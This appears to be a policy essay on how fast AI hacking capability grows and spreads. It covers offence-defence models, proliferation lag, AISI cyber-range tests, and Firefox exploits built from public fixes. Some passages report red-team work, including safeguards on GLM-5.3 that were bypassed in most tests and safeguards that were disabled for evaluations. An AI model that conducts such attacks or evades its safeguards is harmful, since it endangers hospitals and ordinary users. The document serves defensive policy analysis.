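Some contests never reach a stage where defence wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship firing interceptors at incoming missiles. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of success, ten missiles produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten. Adding weapons on both sides therefore always favours the attacker, unless the defender can fire so many interceptors that no missile gets through, which they doubt is possible. Deceptive emails to hospital staff may be more like missiles than like software flaws, since each email has some small chance of fooling somebody, however many others the filters have stopped. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave such attacks, and attacks with pathogens, for later work.

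### Why the largest developers get there first

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders get the same tools at the same time. Restricting access to a model is meant to prevent this, and whether it can depends on who is able to build a capable model and when.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the same fall in costs as Toner. Training a program to recognise images at a certain accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips became cheaper for the same amount of calculation and better algorithms needed less of it.

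Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect, which Toner describes, is that more people can reach a given level of performance each year. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the improvement that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets the largest developer build a better one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a capability that a large developer reaches first, then a medium-sized company, then an individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large developer has moved on to another capability.

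Dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of a few large developers, who then have some time before others catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this time the critical period, which is much the same as Toner's adaptation buffer. They also explain that each new capability brings its own critical period as long as the leaders keep improving. During each one, a developer could use its model to find the flaws that weaker models will soon be able to exploit.

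They think this works only under certain conditions:

- The field must not favour attackers too heavily. A very capable model for predicting proteins might still fail to find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biology already favours offence, and that AI may tilt it further.
- The defender's model must be well ahead of the attacker's. The gap is wide against individuals and narrow against a government that can afford nearly the same computers.
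- Somebody has to pay for the defence, and the law has to allow it. A tool that defends hospital networks may need access to sensitive systems and permission to act without waiting for a person.

The lead also disappears if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model hardly helps anyone. At such a ceiling, the largest developer stops improving in any way that matters, while costs keep falling and smaller developers catch up. If the same happened with finding flaws, defenders would have no better model than attackers, although a large developer could still run many more copies of its model. The outcome would then depend mostly on whether the field favours attack or defence.

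However, a ceiling would make maturity easier to define. If attackers in the hospital example stopped getting faster at three days, officials could set a permanent patching limit of two days. The limit would not tighten while hospitals worked to meet it, but they would be in danger until they did, because every attacker would soon have the best possible tool.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. Relaxing these assumptions can lengthen or shorten the leading developers' lead. They have lengthened it by increasing their spending faster than anyone else and keeping their best algorithms secret. Publishing a model's parameters ends the lead at once, and theft can too. The lead is also less useful if a developer doesn't notice what its model can do until after release,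 which Pilz and colleagues think could happen without rigorous testing.

### How a defender's advantage can erode

Attackers also adapt to defences. If a hospital gets better at spotting intruders, the intruders learn to look like staff. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this with a defender and an attacker who each decide how much to invest in AI.

In the model, the attacker's AI makes attacks stronger, whatever the defender does, and makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect, which Bono calls the adversarial discount, doesn't harm a defender who has no AI.

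To measure who has the advantage, Bono defines an arms race ratio, R:

R = (rise in the chance of a breach from one more unit of attacker AI) / (fall in the chance of a breach from one more unit of defender AI)

If R is below 1, the next unit does more for the defender. If R is above 1, it does more for the attacker. The general formula for a single system is

R = h′(a) × (1 + δ(a)ds) / (h(a) × δ(a)s) + |δ′(a)| × d / δ(a)

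Here a is the attacker's investment and d is the defender's. The function h(a) is how much the attacker's AI strengthens attacks, δ(a) is how effective the defender's AI remains, and s is how much useful information the defender's systems collect. The terms h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change as the attacker invests more.

Both halves of the sum grow with d. The first half grows because each added unit of defence prevents fewer breaches than the one before. The second half, which Bono calls the erosion premium, grows because a defender with more AI in place gives the attacker more to undermine.

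Suppose a hospital without AI has a 20 per cent chance of a breach, and the other values are such that R starts at 0.5. The attacker is deciding whether to start investing in AI.

| Hospital's investment in AI | Chance of a breach | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 11% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.0 |

The hospital begins with a clear advantage and has lost it by the time it has invested one unit, though it is then much safer than when it started. R measures only the effect of the next unit of investment, and Bono calls it a local diagnostic. A rule that lifted restrictions when R fell below 1 would therefore favour hospitals that had done nothing. R is more useful for predicting what attackers will do next. A high R in a well-defended hospital means that attackers have a lot to gain from better AI, so an assessment of its defences is likely to go out of date.

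Bono proves that the race settles at the same outcome wherever it begins, under some conditions on how quickly the discount deepens. A hospital that invests late ends up in the same position as one that invests early, but it suffers more breaches on the way. If that is right, a temporary restriction on attackers would be worth having for the breaches it prevents, but it would not change the outcome.

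The most hopeful result concerns organisations with many systems to protect. If a hospital divides its attention among ten systems and watches each separately, R at the start is ten times higher than for one system, so 0.5 becomes 5. If a warning from any system fully informs the defence of all the others, R returns to 0.5. If only half of that information is shared, R is about 0.9, just low enough for the defender to keep the advantage. Bono expects hospitals to underinvest in sharing warnings, because most of the benefit goes to other hospitals, and to overinvest in their own protection, because part of its effect is just to send attackers elsewhere. He adds these last two points as economic arguments and does not derive them from the model.

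In Bono's model, the attacker can buy more AI, but each unit can do the same things every year because the model includes no new generations of AI.

### Capability that keeps growing

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by US Federal Reserve economists Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, adds growth over time. It treats the attacker's capability as a state variable, a quantity that changes from one moment to the next according to its own equation. The paper is about banks whose AI agents can move money, but the hospitals face a similar problem.

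These models separate detection from prevention. Detection has to keep up with the attacker, so a hospital pays more for it each year as attackers improve. The strongest form of prevention works however capable the attacker is, and the hospital pays for it once. An example is a network where no account can delete the backups.

Nagaraj and Lee compare the cost of detection with the cost of removing the possibility of an attack by adding up all future spending, with later years counting for less. In their illustration, a cost counts for about a tenth less with each year of delay, if the rates are annual. Detection costs 5 units if attackers do not improve, 8 if they improve by 3.75 per cent a year, and 50 if they improve by 9 per cent. The defender's whole budget is 8. Removing the possibility costs 2 in every case.

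They add that these prices are for different kinds of protection, because detection limits damage that the bank can reverse, while removal prevents damage that it can't. A defender who can no longer afford enough detection has to accept some reversible damage and protect what matters most.

Their growth rates are tiny compared with those in the hospital example, where attackers double their speed every six months and so quadruple it in a year. The total cost of detection becomes infinite if attackers improve faster than the discount rate. Taken literally, this means that no hospital could ever rely on detection. But the model fixes the price of a unit of detection, and Pilz and colleagues' access effect suggests that this price should fall steeply as well. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their model has no separate variable for improvements in the defender's own AI.

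Defenders may be able to detect intrusions without fully matching the attacker's capabilities. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who must get past several layers of defence before anyone notices. In this model, a small increase in how fast defenders detect an intrusion, relative to how fast the attacker breaks through, could offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow the attacker down, for example by locking accounts or by requiring a person to approve risky actions, which delays even a more capable attacker.

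Much prevention is only partial, and for this Nagaraj and Lee write two equations, where a is the attacker's capability and P is the amount of prevention the defender has built up:

rate of change of a = a × (μe^(−θP) − δ)

rate of change of P = π − ξa

In the first equation, the attacker's capability grows at a rate μ and decays at a rate δ. Prevention slows this growth, with strength θ, because it leaves fewer targets worth learning to attack. In the second equation, the defender adds prevention at a steady rate π, while the attacker opens up new weaknesses at a rate ξ per unit of capability.

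The two equations have a tipping point. On one side, prevention grows, the attacker's capability shrinks and the danger fades. On the other, the attacker opens new weaknesses faster than the defender can close old ones, until no prevention is left. With illustrative numbers, the tipping point is at a capability of 0.6 and prevention of about 1.6. Solving the equations for other starting points shows that a defender who starts early, when the attacker's capability is 0.3, needs initial prevention of only about 0.7 to end up on the safe side.

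This conflicts with Bono's result. In Bono's model, a head start changes how much damage the defender suffers but not the final outcome. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the same head start can decide the outcome, which is a much stronger reason to hold back an AI model while defenders prepare. The results differ partly because Nagaraj and Lee's defender adds prevention at a constant rate, regardless of the danger. A hospital network that spent more on prevention after each attack might avoid the runaway case.

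In Nagaraj and Lee's model, when prevention is partial, its cost advantage over detection grows without limit only if ξ is zero, meaning that more capable attackers never discover new ways to cause disaster. Otherwise the advantage levels off. Nagaraj and Lee model a single attacker, leave out chance, and call the growth rate of AI attack capability the most important number they don't know.

### Replacing encryption in time

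Cryptographers have a simple readiness test that includes time. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, pointed out that organisations need to replace their encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break it, and sooner still if their data must stay secret for a long time, since thieves can copy it now. The usual statement of Mosca's inequality is that an organisation has to act if

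X + Y > Z

where X is how many years the data must stay secret, Y is how many years the replacement will take, and Z is how many years remain until the quantum computer exists.

Suppose a quantum computer that can break current encryption is 15 years away, so Z is 15. A shop holds card details that must stay secret for at most ten years and can change its encryption in two, so it has three years to spare. A hospital holds a newborn's records, which should stay secret for perhaps 80 years, and some of its equipment will take ten years to replace. That adds up to 90 years, so the hospital would be late even if the quantum computer were 50 years away. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) gives similar ranges, with up to ten years of secrecy for card data, a patient's whole life for medical records, and 10 to 20 years or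 more to replace embedded systems. It concludes that a single timeline for every sector makes little sense.

Mosca's inequality is a better test than a condition such as "the hospital uses strong encryption", because it compares the work remaining with the time left to do it. A hospital can fail this test today even if no attacker can read its encrypted data yet.

Mosca's inequality needs a date for the quantum computer, which nobody has. *GAUGE* (2026) replaces the date with a probability, so that an organisation should switch once the chance of a code-breaking machine passes a certain level. Mosca's inequality is then the special case where the date is certain. Any official deadline therefore contains a forecast, even if nobody states it. According to *GAUGE*, the US standards agency's 2035 date for ending the use of vulnerable encryption is defensible for data that needs protecting only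 briefly, but leaves long-lived data underprotected. A fixed readiness condition for AI contains a similar unstated forecast of what attackers will be able to do when officials lift the restriction.

The time a defence takes should also include the organisation's delay in starting. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum, counts the time before anyone starts replacing their cryptography. If work began in 2026, it would finish between about 2029 and 2031, well before 2035, an early date for a quantum computer that could break the existing cryptography. The networks would be in danger only if arguments delayed the start until about 2033. Hospitals that could not be ordered to install a patch may well take longer to start than to do the work.

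The inequality gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) tries to rank systems by how much money each year of delay would cost, counting ordinary break-ins as well as future quantum ones, since a hospital with a limited budget has to choose what to fix first. The inequality also assumes the replacement is sound, which SIKE was not.

### Always a few months behind

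Hospitals that replaced the encryption a quantum computer could break would be done with that threat, at least until someone broke the replacement. But AI makes a new level of attack possible every few months, and hospitals have to start their defensive work again each time.

The following is a simple illustration, and nobody has tested it as a prediction. Three numbers describe the race:

- L, the proliferation lag, is the number of months before a new capability reaches models that attackers can use freely.
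- A, the absorption time, is the number of months defenders need to adjust to that capability once it exists.
- T, the doubling time, is the number of months in which attack capability doubles.

At any moment, attackers have the capability that was new L months ago, and defenders are ready for the capability that was new A months ago. If A is no larger than L, defenders are ready in time. If A is larger, they trail by A − L months. Since capability doubles every T months, attackers are ahead by a factor of

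2^((A − L) / T)

Take A = 12, L = 6 and T = 4.7. The values for L and T come from measurements that the next section examines, and A is a guess. Defenders trail by six months, and attackers have about 2.4 times the capability that defenders are ready for. Other values give quite different results:

| A | L | T | Months behind | Capability factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 4.7 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 3 | 4.7 | 9 | 3.8 |
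| 12 | 6 | 9.4 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 6 | 4.7 | 18 | 14 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.7 | 0 | 1 |

The number of months does not depend on T, so slower AI progress would shrink the factor but still leave defenders six months behind. As long as A and L stay the same, the gap doesn't grow, but defenders never catch up because they improve at the same rate as attackers.

The hospitals could close the gap by shortening A, for example if AI tools helped them test and install patches in six months. Good forecasts also narrow the gap. The three months of warning in Toner's example would halve it to three months and reduce the factor to about 1.6.

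Officials could also lengthen L. Suppose every developer delayed the release of freely available models by A − L, which is six months here:

| Frontier model appears | Free equivalent without a delay | Defenders are ready | Free equivalent with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 24 |

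With the delay, attackers get each capability in the month when defenders are ready for it. This is again a rolling restriction. No model stays restricted for more than twelve months, but as long as better models keep appearing, the models from the last twelve months are always restricted.

The delay works only if rivals keep to it too. L depends on when someone first releases a capable free model. If nine developers wait until month 12 and a tenth publishes in month 6, attackers have the capability in month 6. The nine have lost six months of business, and their customers may have lost six months of useful work. A thief who publishes stolen parameters has the same effect as the tenth developer.

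Delay can also backfire by making A longer if defenders have to wait for strong models too. If A rises from 12 to 15 months, the six-month delay leaves them three months behind. Delay therefore works best when defenders get early access, as in Project Glasswing.

Among other simplifications, the illustration treats the ability to attack as one number that grows smoothly, although AI progress in finding flaws has come in jumps. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that hacking favours offence and nine that it favours defence. For instance, attackers can choose when to strike, but defenders design the networks under attack. He examined how AI might change each argument and concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI will help.

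The illustration also gives every defender the same absorption time. A software company may adjust in weeks and a small hospital in years, so any single delay will be too long for some and too short for others. A factor of 2.4 on a capability test also need not mean 2.4 times the harm. Being six months behind might do little damage if hospitals had a wide safety margin, but even one month could be harmful if they had none.

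### A stock of flaws that refills

Another way to think about the race is to count what is left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that programmers add no new flaws, so a good enough defender eventually finds them all. In practice programmers keep writing new code. A simple stock model, which is also only an illustration, adds this:

dV/dt = b − fV

V is the number of flaws in the hospitals' software that somebody could find with current tools, and dV/dt is how fast that number changes. Each month, programmers add b new flaws, and defenders find and fix a fraction f of the remaining flaws.

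The stock of flaws settles at V = b/f, where programmers add flaws as fast as defenders fix them. If programmers add 20 flaws a month (b) and defenders fix a tenth of the stock each month (f), it settles at 200. If a better model lets defenders fix at a rate of 0.4 a month, the stock falls towards 50, reaching about 64 after six months. It never reaches zero unless programmers stop adding flaws. They could add fewer by using memory-safe languages, or more if AI lets them write far more code without checking it as carefully. Doubling b to 40 would raise the final stock from 50 to 100.

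The hospitals would therefore never meet a maturity condition of "no flaws", but they could meet a condition such as "fewer than 60 flaws" and go on meeting it.

A new model can change this overnight if it finds flaws that earlier tools could not. These flaws were already in the software, but nobody could exploit them because nobody could find them. If the model reveals 300 of them, the stock jumps from 50 to 350 although no programmer has made a new mistake, and hospitals that were mature the day before now fail the condition.

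If only defenders have access to the model for the first six months, they can repair some of the new flaws before attackers can use it to find them. At a repair rate of 0.4 a month, about 27 of the 300 flaws would remain when attackers got access. At the old rate of 0.1, about 165 would remain. The value of the six-month restriction therefore depends on how fast defenders can repair what they find.

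If another model arrives every six months and each reveals 300 more flaws, the stock never settles. With f at 0.4, it swings between about 80 just before each new model and 380 just after. With f at 0.1, it swings between about 565 and 865. Whether this continues depends on how many hidden flaws there are. If old code contains a limited number, each new model should reveal fewer, and the swings should shrink until only new code adds to the stock, which would be Garfinkel and Dafoe's saturation. A later section covers the evidence on whether repeated scans keep finding flaws, which comes from software that defenders have been scanning with restricted models.

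The stock model also leaves out differences that matter to a hospital. It counts a flaw in the canteen's ordering system the same as one in the software that monitors patients. It treats a flaw as gone once defenders have fixed it, so f has to include the weeks a hospital takes to install the patch. An AI model that finds flaws ten times faster may therefore hardly change f if hospitals install patches no faster than before. Lohn lists as an offensive advantage that an attacker needs only one success. Reducing 300 flaws to 27 makes a way in harder to find, but an attacker who finds any one of the 27 may still get into the hospital.

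## Tests of how fast attack capability grows and spreads

The doubling time and proliferation lag in that illustration came from controlled tests in which researchers give AI models hacking exercises and record how far they get. Most of the public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

### The cyber time horizon

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how AISI ranks models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete. AISI tests models on self-contained exercises that involve finding and exploiting a weakness in a system. Human experts completed more than a third of the exercises under timed conditions, and experts estimated how long the rest would take. AISI runs a model on all the exercises and works out its cyber time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert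 time, that it can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it should succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

AISI gives every attempt the same budget of 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare older and newer models.

AISI estimates how quickly the horizon doubles by fitting an exponential curve to the models that were the best of their time. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to 45 minutes on the first estimate and to 94 minutes on the second. An official who wrote a readiness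 condition in November and allowed for a year of progress would have prepared for attackers with about half the horizon implied by the February estimate.

Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks of its own and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Measured from 2019, the doubling time is 9.8 months. So 4.7 months is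 a fair middle value for the period before Mythos Preview, but doubling may have been faster since.

The token budget can matter as much as the model's age. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which an attacker who can pay for the extra tokens gets immediately.

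### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack on a company takes many steps, and a failure at any of them can end it. AISI tests AI models on such attacks in simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attacker's task as stealing data from a protected internal database.

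In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview improved without a new model name or a public release, so a rating of one version of a model may be too low for the next.

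Both networks were easy targets because the attacker started inside, the builders had planted a route to the goal, and nobody was defending. AISI therefore spent part of 2026 on harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results for the hardest so far.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Its security controls are much stronger than those in The Last Ones and include automated protection on its machines, and it has no deliberate way in. The models received only the goal of taking administrative control of the research part of the network.

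| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

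AISI listed many reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature that ran poorly in the simulation. The machines lacked the latest patches, and no person or AI was watching for intruders. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models skip breaking in from outside, so the result is better evidence of what they can do once inside than of how they would get in.

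But GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network, with the same mistake, and failed every time. The weaknesses in the simulation may explain why Zero Energy was solvable at all, but not why only the newer models solved it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The developers of all these models can cut off a user who misuses them, but nobody can cut off a user of an open-weight model. The proliferation lag therefore determines when a result like the one on Zero Energy applies to attackers in general.

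In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag between open-weight and frontier models. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On the short exercises, it performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. These two comparisons give a lag of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

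AISI trusts the short exercises more than the simulated networks, because it has 70 exercises and only a few networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled partway through The Last Ones because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Better software that keeps a model on track might fix the second problem without a better model. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably overestimates their lag slightly.

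Open-weight models would also be cheaper for attackers. At advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, but that model got less far.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. Their joint assessment, which CAISI (2026) published on 23 July and later updated, found it well behind the best American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, it scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76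 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not do so on any.

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Open-weight models were therefore about three months behind if one success in ten counts, and much further behind if it doesn't. It might count for a criminal who can cheaply repeat an attack on many companies. A hospital assessing its risk would want to know both when a model first succeeded and how often it succeeds.

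The next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic had announced as new in Mythos Preview in April. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor that had withheld its own model because it expected such capabilities to spread. However, CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

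For GLM-5.3, Epoch AI reports a lag of six to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index that combines results from many hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores as of October:

| Model | Released | Epoch's cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
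| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 171 |

Epoch AI's comparison does not show that the lag has grown since July, because Epoch AI and AISI measure it differently. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open-weight one. Epoch AI counts back from the date of its comparison in October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. By AISI's method, the lag between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.3, which slightly outscored it, is about five months, within AISI's range. Epoch AI also warns that some scores rest on only a few tests.

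Epoch AI's number is the better guide to what attackers can use on a given day, because it includes the wait for the next open-weight release, while AISI's better indicates how long a newly withheld model is likely to stay ahead. AISI's number is also the closer match for the illustration with L and A, which tracks when each capability becomes freely available. The six months used in that illustration is near the top of AISI's range.

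Other estimates vary with the test. Lyptus Research put open models 5.7 months behind on its hacking tasks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general ability and found on 3 December that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A lag in general ability isn't a reliable measure of the lag in hacking, especially since hacking ability jumped in April.

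### Firefox and Chrome

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an attacker with a free model could use the patch gap against ordinary people. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so a security fix can appear in the published code before users receive the update that contains it.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to simulate a low-skilled attacker. For each Firefox version, the model had up to 48 hours and received only information that was public when that version came out. An attempt counted as successful if visiting a web page was enough for a file on the visitor's computer to be read and sent to the attacker. They ran the experiment offline against their own machines.

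GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. It never refused, and no provider's safeguards intervened, though Ament and colleagues had described the work as a security exercise.

The $1,000 is the cost of each additional attack once everything is working. Ament and colleagues had spent over $100,000 on Firefox by then, including the cost of running experiments and building a realistic test environment. An attacker would have to pay some of that too, at least the first time.

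Anthropic had run a similar test with Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. This figure isn't directly comparable with six out of six, because Anthropic tested individual patches, while an attacker targeting one release of Firefox can choose the most useful of its pending fixes. Anthropic's exploits also had to do more than read a file.

This is a problem for the fixed patching time in the hospital example. Firefox now ships an update every week, which would satisfy a rule that users must get fixes within 14 days. But a nurse who installed every update on the day it came out would still have been exposed in all six cases, because the attacker started from a fix that her newest version did not yet contain. A stricter rule would have to cover the time before the update ships, which neither the nurse nor the hospital can control.

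The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla, and recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Mozilla fixed the flaw in its 27 October release, which should make similar attacks harder. Keeping fixes private would help less than it seems to, because Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build complete exploits for 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

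Ament and colleagues made a similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser, spent about $100,000 on computing, and failed. Chrome also ships weekly updates, so the speed of its releases is probably not the whole explanation. The difference might lie in Chrome's internal barriers, in how much its published fixes reveal, or in how well the researchers' set-up suited each browser, but they do not claim to know.

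The same model, in the same season and with a similar budget, got through one browser and not the other. This matters for the argument about fixed defences because software design can make a large difference to what a given attacker achieves. The result gives some support to a condition such as "hospitals use only browsers that survive this test", which would reward Google's work and give other developers a reason to catch up.

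But the failure is poor evidence of how long Chrome would hold. Ament and colleagues call it weak evidence even about the present, because better instructions might have succeeded, and they expected a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, within weeks. The ExploitBench results suggest that some of Chrome's protection does weaken as models improve. In July, Kimi K3 could not take over Chrome's code-running engine using any of the 41 known flaws, while the best American models did so with about half of them. That engine is only one part of the browser, and taking it over in a test falls far short of compromising a user's computer. Still, the protection that stopped Kimi K3 did not always stop stronger models, so it was not a capability-independent defence.

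A successful attack in a test is stronger evidence than a failed one. One success is enough to show that Firefox was vulnerable. Spending $100,000 on Chrome without success shows only that an attack would cost more than that with this model and this method, and a foreign intelligence service could spend a hundred times as much.

### What the tests leave out

None of AISI's simulated networks had people looking for the intruder. The Last Ones has no penalty for actions that would trigger an alarm, and even Zero Energy had only automated protection. In a hospital, a competent security team might shut out an easily detected attacker after an hour, however skilled he is at each step.

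Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The newer model was better at finding and exploiting flaws, scoring 100 per cent against 85, but the two were practically equal at evading detection, at 52 and 51 per cent. If evasion improves more slowly than other attack skills, defenders who invest in detection would keep their advantage for longer than the time horizons suggest. However, this is one comparison between two models, and later models may be trained or equipped to evade detection better.

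The simulated networks may also be harder to attack than real ones. Zero Energy has no old equipment and no staff who might open a malicious email, and its security is better than that of most English hospitals in 2017. It also leaves out cloud services, which most organisations rely on. An attack on a real hospital network could therefore be easier or harder than in the tests, and the results alone don't show which.

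All these tests also leave out the defender's own use of AI. The target stays the same while the attacker gets better, but a hospital's suppliers could use GPT-6.2 Astra to find the weaknesses in their network before anyone else does. Ament and colleagues state that they make no claim about the overall balance between offence and defence.

Results also depend on scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls when it tries again. AISI uses simple scaffolding in its time horizon tests, and says that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the Zero Energy results. A published score is therefore a lower limit on what a determined attacker could get from the same model. What attackers can get from an open-weight model can keep rising for years after release, because anyone can go on improving the scaffolding.

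### Thresholds tied to a test

If officials decided to restrict models with cyber time horizons longer than 24 hours, they could not use AISI's task collection to identify them. Its longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth whenever AISI removed the token limit. These models' horizons are too long for the collection to measure. AISI can still calculate a figure for them because the limit of 2.5 million tokens makes them fail some tasks. Without the limit, they succeed too often for the calculation to work.

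AISI therefore has to choose between a measurement it can compare across years and one that reflects what attackers can do. Its trend line continues only because a limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps the test artificially hard. Real attackers have no reason to stop there, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. The test probably understates what attackers can do by more with each new model, since newer models gain the most from larger budgets.

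Harder tests take months to build. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, experts spent five months building Zero Energy. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon of the best models slightly more than doubles in that time. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer", but two models solved it the first time AISI tried them. A condition such as "restrict any model that can solve Zero Energy" would have separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors but then stopped distinguishing between new models, because every later model from the leading companies will probably solve it.

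When testers replace an outdated test, the same score threshold no longer marks the same level of capability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, which OpenAI also used, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the drop may be because a model can have read about older flaws in training. A rule that restricts every model scoring above 50 per cent would restrict Astra on the old version but not on the new one. Testers can reduce this problem by running older models on both versions and using the results to convert one scale into the other, as long as some of those models score between zero and 100 per cent on both.

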